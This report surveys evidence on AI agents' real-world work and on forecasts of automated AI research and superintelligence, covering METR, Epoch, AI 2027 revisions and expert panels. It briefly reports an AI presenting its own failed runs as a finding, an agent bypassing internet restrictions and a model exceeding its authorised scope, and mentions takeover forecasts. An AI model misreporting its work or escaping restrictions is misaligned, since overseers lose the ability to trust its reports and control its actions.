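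An agent can save time even if it fails more often than it succeeds. Suppose a researcher delegates a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, spends 20 minutes checking the result and does the whole job by hand if the agent has failed. The expected time is 20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes, which saves about an hour. The saving disappears if checking takes more than 83 minutes. Researchers can save more time if a short hint gets a failing run to succeed, although that run would no longer count as a success under OpenAI's November measure.

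The effort needed to check an agent's work matters as much as how often the agent succeeds. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" that needs close review, and work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take a long time to correct. In October, one day after releasing a set of mathematical results from an internal model, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

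OpenAI's researchers ran about 11 times as much agent work per day in October as in May, but the company's models have not improved nearly 11 times as fast. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14. OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on the internal version than on the original. Some of the effect of the extra agent work may not have appeared yet, since a model released in November depends on research from many months earlier.

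### Epoch's own jobs

Epoch applied a more demanding standard, whether a model's work is good enough to accept from an employee. In February its researcher Anson Ho gave AI a set of tasks from his own job, and it failed them all. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test in October that used Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. That test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

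Epoch judged each result against a list of requirements that it would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that the remaining 35% may be the hardest part. For instance, the models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

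In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion might have accepted this finding. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

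Epoch repeated the test with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index. Epoch produces both the index and the test and has no obvious reason to make either look worse, so selective evidence is unlikely to explain the contrast. However, the test covers only eleven tasks from a single research group, which is a small sample of the world's office work.

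The test could also make progress look slower than it is. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. The number of removed tasks would then be a better measure of progress than the average score.

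### When only complete work counts

Scores fall much further when a client or grader accepts only a finished product. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects in fields such as product design, game development and data analysis. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reported the results at its launch in October 2025. Judges considered whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 0.8%. A reader's comment under Hong and colleagues' article puts the number of projects at 240, so Manus would have passed on six and Gemini on two. These agents are more than a year old, so their scores are a starting point and don't show how well the flagship models of December 2026 perform.

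AA-Briefcase, from Artificial Analysis, tests models on weeks' worth of office work spread over thousands of emails, chat messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable output, while stronger ones covered the obvious points but missed details that required combining several sources.

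Simple probability explains much of the distance between partial and complete success. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements aren't independent, because a model that misreads the brief will fail several at once. But the pattern should hold roughly. This matters for forecasts because a model can improve for a long time while clients accept almost none of its work, and then a further improvement of the same kind can make much of it acceptable.

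OpenAI reports better results on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. According to IBTimes UK, the second version consists of longer projects in consulting, finance and design, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while generating 22% fewer tokens. The gain doesn't measure how much of the model's work a client could use.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval chooses its fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks are already not worth the price of Fable 5.2. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. That choice is sensible for following the frontier, but because it leaves out ordinary work, the benchmark would be a poor way to estimate how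 much of that work AI can do.

Open-ended research is harder to grade, so METR has tried measuring it in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each further 1% speedup. It gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise.

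METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and the agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the models' ideas usable in principle, but many weren't very original. METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. If the easy improvements came first, the next 1% would now cost people more than $2,500, and the agents would compare better.

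### Naam's case against the benchmark extrapolations

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam makes the fullest argument that data from inside the companies contradict the popular charts. He starts with METR's 80% time horizon, which grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, forecasters often use the five-point rule to convert scores on Epoch's index into task lengths. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, applied the rule to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

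Naam then estimates the same quantity from the companies' own data. On a chart Google included in its release of Gemini 4 Argon, models succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, which is higher than OpenAI's data imply because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools agents use.

| | 80% horizon at work | Extrapolation is longer by | Implied extrapolation |
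|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes | 33 times | about 9 hours |
| Google | 9 minutes | 41 times | about 6 hours |

He calculates that AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, overestimates the length of real tasks that AI agents can complete by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in either that scenario or an extension of METR's chart. He attributes the error to benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks a program can grade.

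Hanania, a political commentator who regards AI as a normal technology, has already cited this argument in reply to a critic who had extended METR's and Epoch's trends to very short timelines. For forecasting timelines, the growth rate matters far more than the size of the gap today. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work doubled every 4.3 months, as the five-point rule implies, they would reach today's extrapolated level in about 22 months. Naam recognises this, which is why his argument depends mostly on his second claim.

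### How much of the gap is in the measurement

METR times people who are new to a project, so its horizons should be longer than horizons on familiar work. Naam expects a difference of up to tenfold and notes that AI 2027 also allowed for a significant gap. METR's test on its own code gave factors of 5 to 18. Dividing Naam's gaps by those factors leaves OpenAI's data 1.8 to 6.6 times below the extrapolation and Google's 2.3 to 8.2 times below.

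But the correction only applies if the companies estimated how long an experienced insider would take. OpenAI describes its measure simply as the time a human would take. If that means an outsider with general skills, its hours are already comparable with METR's and the whole gap remains. Subject knowledge also affects the time, as well as familiarity with the code. *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, a blog post on METR's original paper, points out that someone who knew the code would be faster at the task of speeding up code for graphics chips, while someone who knew nothing about such chips would be slower.

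Ambiguous requests can greatly shorten the measured 80% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible because the researcher left out something essential or a tool was broken. The agent then has to complete 94% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of all requests. On a METR-style curve drawn through OpenAI's two October figures, this shortens the 80% horizon about eightfold but the 50% horizon only 1.7-fold. Naam tested different corrections and found that his overall conclusions barely changed, but the exact ratio of 33 is still less certain than the claim that the gap is large.

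People would also fail some of these requests. On METR's tasks longer than a minute, skilled people succeeded in only about half of their attempts. It would be fairer to compare an agent that has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes with a colleague who received the same vague message and could ask no questions than with one who always finishes.

These corrections narrow the gap but don't close it. Epoch found that no model met the requirements it wrote for its own staff's work, so OpenAI's classifier and careless requests don't fully explain the shortfall.

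### Whether the gap is widening

OpenAI's two bands of task length allow a rough check on growth. If each band stands for its geometric midpoint, about 170 and 339 minutes, METR's curve gives these horizons:

| | March | October | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons would have grown 3.9-fold. The 50% horizon at OpenAI grew somewhat more slowly, doubling about every five months, and the 80% horizon hardly grew at all. On its face, this supports Naam.

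The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the success rate, though. If the March rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 50% horizon for March would be 35 minutes. It would have grown 3.9-fold, the same as METR's, and the 80% horizon would have nearly tripled. A small change in what researchers delegated could easily move the rate by two points. The 80% horizon is also far below both bands, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

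Naam worked from OpenAI's fuller charts, which give his 80% figures a better basis than this. But he compares growth only from June to October. At one doubling every 4.3 months, the extrapolated horizon would have grown only about 1.9-fold in that time. Even if OpenAI's 80% horizon didn't grow at all, the gap would have widened by less than a factor of two. Harder requests or a few more broken tools could have had that effect.

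The 50% and 80% horizons may be growing at different rates for another reason. If vague requests and tool faults hold down the success rate on short tasks, better models will raise it mainly on long ones. The 50% horizon would then keep growing while the 80% horizon stayed nearly flat. In that case, the flat 80% horizon would reflect how OpenAI's staff and software work with the models, and clearer instructions or better tools could raise it quickly. It would still limit a company that wants to run agents unsupervised.

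The best available argument against a widening gap is METR's earlier finding that models do worse on messy tasks but improve on them at a similar pace. However, that finding is from 2025, and even those tasks were scored automatically. So the benchmark and workplace evidence clearly conflict about the level of AI capability, by a factor of at least two and possibly 30 or more. They may also conflict about how fast it is growing at high success rates, but a few months of data on a changing mix of tasks can't establish that.

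OpenAI could test this directly by saving a sample of its researchers' requests from March, with the files as they were then, and giving each new model the same sample. The mix of tasks would stay constant, so any change in success would come from the models and their tools.

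## AI 2027 and its revisions: forecasting from capability trends

Naam's dispute with the benchmark charts matters most to people who use them to put dates on future AI advances. The best known of these people work at the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes the following few years through a detailed story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, with one ending in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. In the outline given by Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028.

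The project has since revised its dates several times. It forecasts these milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

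These definitions don't depend on any benchmark, which is an advantage when benchmarks saturate within months. But no company is likely to make the choice they describe, so people may disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone.

### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's model measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computation, a training run that uses it has twice the effective compute. The model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In August 2026 the project put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. How much effective compute an Automated Coder needs is hard to estimate, and the project does so in three ways.

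The original method uses METR's time horizon. The forecaster picks the horizon an Automated Coder would need and calculates when the trend will reach it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for the 80% horizon from three years of human work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

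Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in the spring of 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is nine doublings away. At four months per doubling, models would reach it in three years, in spring 2029. Requiring a three-year horizon adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months. But if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first nine take two years instead of three.

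Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that relying on the horizon trend is a serious weakness. People disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards, and nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. So in August they added two other methods.

The one they like best uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An engineer who gets no benefit from AI has an uplift of 1, so uplift minus 1 measures the extra work that AI provides. The simple version of the method assumes that this extra part grows exponentially:

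months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

- U_now is today's coding uplift. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2.
- D is the doubling time of uplift minus 1, for which he used five months.
- U_AC is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, for which he used 20.

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that takes 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. Changing one input at a time shows what the date depends on:

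| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The two alternative values for today's uplift come from a METR study and an Anthropic staff survey. METR estimated the uplift at between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average in Anthropic's survey, from April 2026, was 4. Staff later reported a 12-fold productivity gain to METR. That figure covers more than coding, but using it in the formula gives an Automated Coder in about four months, or February 2027. The date therefore changes by more than two years depending on whether the uplift value comes from a controlled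 study or a staff poll.

The doubling time also comes from surveys. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. The amount above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. A footnote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Mythos Preview was well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, so the forecasters replaced its release date with the date on which the trend would have reached its score. This change lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he trusts the judgement of colleagues who think growth is slower.

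He argues that staff exaggeration doesn't distort the trend unless it grows over time. That's true if staff inflate the extra part by the same factor in both surveys. However, the earlier figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean, so the comparison is rough even if everyone answered honestly.

In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as the Automated Coder milestone approaches. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and each remaining human task becomes a bigger bottleneck as AI gets faster. Far from the milestone, growth looks nearly exponential.

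The third method uses revenue. The leading developer's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The forecasters guess the run rate a company would have when it reaches the Automated Coder, then estimate when the index will reach the level that corresponds to that revenue. For example, growing from $60 billion to $600 billion would take 12 months at tenfold growth a year and 15 months at sixfold. Lifland and colleagues expect growth to slow and use five- to sevenfold a year. They accept that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, neither of which is a good measure of coding ability.

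All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date. He says he guessed the inputs without first working out the results, and the agreement makes him somewhat more confident. Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his own inputs for it. The dates agree more closely than I would have expected from unrelated methods, but the same people choose the inputs for all three, and every method uses the same forecast of effective compute. If that forecast is too high, all three dates are too early.

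Lifland and Brendan Halstead then adjust the model's output by hand. Lifland moves his dates later because the model may contain unknown mistakes and because training data could run short. Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### How the dates have moved

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 says that 2027 was its authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a lot when a forecast has a long tail. In August 2026, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 10% chance after October 2070.

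In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the project's previous model had. The Japanese technology editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported central dates of May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributed the delay to limits on power, data centres and chips. Another major reason, according to the project, was that it now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR's findings at Anthropic challenged that assumption.

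The authors' own medians moved forward again in 2026:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
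| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is for a harder milestone than the first three, so comparing it with August's dates for the Automated Coder understates the change in November. Lifland's median for the SAR became about three years earlier in less than three months.

The project also graded its predictions for 2025 and found that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 13 months of the scenario take 20 months, and Kokotajlo and colleagues calculated in April that the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. In August they raised their estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

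The 65% average combines very different results. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI, pointed out that it mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The grading put revenue at 80% of the prediction but uplift, the measure closest to the scenario's main claim, at only 17%. A reply from the forecasters' side noted that revenue later overtook the prediction. Their August grading also acknowledged some misses. China hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, and the American companies' security was weaker than in the scenario.

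### Why November put the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) released *Q3.5 Timelines Update* five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They all now expected a SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028. METR's report influenced them more than any other evidence.

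On METR's figures, the pace of progress had risen to 1.9 times its old level, and AI accounted for 80% of that 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Adding 0.72 to the old pace of 1 gives 1.72, which matches the forecasters' estimate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold relative to historical levels. The earlier multiplier of 1.6 instead compared today's pace with what it would be without AI's additional help. With the same 80% share, METR's low and high values of 1.3 and 3 would give 1.24 and 2.6.

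In *AI 2027*, AI speeds up progress by that much about five months later, in the spring of 2027, so reality is five months ahead on this measure. This doesn't contradict August's broader grading, in which events were running behind the scenario, because the comparison covers only one quantity at one company. The reversal is still striking, because uplift had lagged well behind most of the scenario's other predictions. AI's effect on research may have jumped within a year, or the estimates of it may be too unreliable to grade a scenario with.

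Lifland and colleagues used several simple models to turn the faster pace into a date:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
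| Tom Davidson's toy model of self-accelerating software progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The first model assumes no further acceleration and still puts the SAR in 2027. The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and because, in the runs that match METR's estimate, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher. Research taste is the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worth running. If the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later because the growth from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than in most of those runs.

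This outcome was very unlikely under the full model. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. If METR's evidence is ten times as likely under a speed-up that large as under a smaller one, the 4% rises to 29%. A reader who trusted the August model should therefore shorten their timelines considerably and still think that 1.7 is probably too high. The forecasters instead concluded that their model had gone wrong somewhere. They examined several possible causes in a preliminary analysis but reached no strong conclusions.

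### Whether the speed-up compounds

An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop, in which better models speed up research enough to produce the next improvement even sooner. A one-time doubling in the pace of progress would bring every later milestone closer, but it wouldn't cause an explosion.

In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's Ajeya Cotra explains why the speed-up in researchers' work must already be much larger than two. She didn't work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted report. Her argument goes as follows:

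1. Capabilities grow through more training computation and through better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, their growth has to rise about 2.5- to 3-fold to double the total. She widens this to 2- to 3-fold to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments don't get more computation, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, which is 4- to 9-fold.
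3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, she thinks the necessary uplift may be about 10.

Tenfold uplift means that researchers do everything ten times faster. Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report. But METR considers those reports very weak evidence, and Cotra's own figure changes a good deal with the assumptions. If labour counted for two-thirds of research output instead of half, the 4- to 9-fold range in step 2 would shrink to about 3- to 5-fold.

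The third step is also the main reason the loop might not run away. Suppose each step of progress doubles the speed of research and the next step takes six months. What happens afterwards depends on how much more work each step needs than the last:

| Work needed, relative to the previous step | Length of the next four steps, in months | Total if this continues |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.8 | 12 months |
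| 1.5 times | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 24 months |
| 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | No limit |
| 2.5 times | 6, 7.5, 9.4, 11.7 | No limit |

In the first two rows, an unlimited number of steps fits, in theory, into a year or two. In the third row, progress stays fast but steady, and in the fourth it slows down. All four rows begin with the same six-month step, so a single measurement of a doubled pace is compatible with any of them. To tell them apart, METR's data would have to show the pace rising over several model generations. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again in recent months.

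OpenAI's experience is evidence against strong compounding so far. Its researchers' use of agents grew about 11-fold between May and October, but Mother Jones describes the increase in its models' pace of progress as small. It also notes that OpenAI published richer data than METR could. However, the agents' extra work may take months to show up in new models, and OpenAI's index differs from Anthropic's.

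### Bottlenecks, and what the index measures

The forecasts also depend on the rest of the research process keeping up with the AI. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but Anthropic removed the details from the public report. The forecasters' August post describes several bottlenecks that their model leaves out or treats roughly. The model assumes that training data improve in proportion to algorithms. Until August, it also ignored the time needed to retrain AI models with new methods, and adding this made very fast progress less likely. Halstead suspects that other steps must happen in sequence, so he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations. The model also leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips, which would speed up progress.

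Halstead also raises the possibility that AI's technical skill will grow faster than its judgement and reliability. The events of 2026 make this more plausible. If researchers have to supervise every agent because they can't trust it, further gains in skill will add less and less to their output.

The SAR forecast also assumes that higher index scores bring similar gains in research ability, but AI performance can differ widely between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of four. Horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies appear to be two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, which implies that horizons on the easily checked tasks are 40 to 60 times longer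 than on internal ones, a gap of between five and six doublings. Naam thinks the gap between benchmarks and company work is growing, but Redwood Research does not see the gap between METR's tasks and internal ones growing rapidly.

Research taste would be a better guide than coding scores, but it's hard to test. The August post reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks where a program can check the choice. By contrast, when models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, the researchers found none of them useful. A company that wants to replace its researchers needs AI that can do work like designing useful evaluations.

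### The case for later dates

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of the evidence but disagrees with the forecast. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he changed his mind only slightly after METR's report because he had already expected something like it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In his review of the November update, he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

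He thinks some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a real possibility. He also suspects that much of the sudden change came from people who had ignored earlier evidence. The observations are noisy, and small errors in the estimated rate of acceleration produce large errors in the forecast date. The table of four feedback loops above supports him, since a modest difference in how quickly research gets harder determines whether growth explodes or stays steady.

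The economist Robin Hanson is much more sceptical. His Overcoming Bias post *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists other explanations for METR's result, including a one-time jump, saturated benchmarks and companies tuning their models to the measures. He also doubts that large gains in maths and coding will carry over to most other jobs, because he thinks intelligence consists of many separate abilities rather than a few general ones. As evidence, he says total pay for programmers hasn't noticeably risen, though economists would expect it to rise if AI had made them much more productive.

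Hanson's argument about separate abilities applies more strongly to TED-AI than to the SAR. AI research consists largely of coding and experiments, so a system could be superhuman at it and still be a poor lawyer or salesperson. The AI Futures forecasters expect the SAR to close that gap quickly by inventing better training methods. If Hanson is right, each new field would also need its own data and effort, and getting from the SAR to TED-AI would take much longer.

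### What Cotra and Christiano forecast

Cotra's most quoted claim is that AI could reach superintelligence within a year. She makes it conditional on the acceleration compounding and calls it a naive extrapolation. The scenario roughly matches the first row of the table, where new ideas don't get harder to find. She also writes that the public debate needs far more and better concrete evidence.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, spoke in a personal capacity in a series of talks in November. According to Mother Jones, he sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. This doesn't mean he considers a disaster in that period more likely than not. Zvi summarises his view as saying that AI could take over within six to 12 months if progress continues on its present course. Christiano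 wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better.

These forecasts are less independent than they look. They all rely on the same redacted report, Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on Cotra's post before she published it, and Cotra and Christiano are married. Mother Jones reports that even within this community, most people expect such extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

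### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Before August, the AI Futures forecasters hadn't agreed on whether their dates allowed for government action and other slowdowns. Their supporting documents implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed the opposite. Their dates now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The November dates also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

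A forecast that assumes nobody slows down can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. Suppose a SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so a SAR in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

AI companies paused or delayed training several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic has also postponed its next pretraining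 run to January.

A pause that stops all progress for six weeks delays the milestone by six weeks. The pauses so far probably delay it by less than their full length, because researchers could keep working on methods or with older models. If a rival continues and takes the lead, the date at which some company first reaches a SAR may barely move. Changing today's uplift from 2 to 1.2 in the simple model moves the Automated Coder date by a year, so the effect of the pauses so far is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

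OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after that report. Cancelling a release delays customer access and outside measurement, but it affects the SAR only if it also changes what the company's researchers can use. The reason for the cancellation may matter more, because a model that exceeds its authority needs close supervision. That is the bottleneck Halstead described, and it would slow research even if no company chose to pause.

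A longer slowdown is possible but contested. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for one, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. In early December Amodei published a second essay, which Zvi describes as a five-part plan for legislation. The AI Futures forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope the condition their dates depend on will not be met.

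Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters are much worse at predicting politics than technical progress. Most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, held up, including chatbots that reason in writing and then become agents, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. Leaving politics out keeps the forecasters within the field where their record is good, but anyone planning for 2027 still has to estimate the probability of political developments themselves.

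## Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The AI Futures forecasters are a handful of people who comment on each other's drafts. Other organisations pool the judgement of hundreds or thousands of people, and their median dates for general AI range from 2028 to 2050. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

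### Who answers, and what they are asked

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The experts include people outside AI research. *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports answers from 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks.

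LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
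- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, and the year they would expect if that happens. A footnote to the same report describes a stricter test, in which AI beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it isn't entirely clear which standard panellists had in mind.

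Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and forecast. It combines its users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and its staff resolve each question against written criteria. It has two main questions on general AI, and both ask when someone will build, test and publicly announce a single system that passes four tests:

| | "Weakly general" AI | "First general" AI |
|---|---|---|
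| Conversation | A Turing test by text | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge or language | 90% on a common-sense language test | 90% on average on MMLU, and 75% in every subject |
| Maths or coding | 75th percentile in SAT maths | 90% on interview-level coding problems |
| Action | Explore all of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assemble a complex model car by robot, from written instructions |

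AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Its latest survey came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. The group thinks researchers at the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

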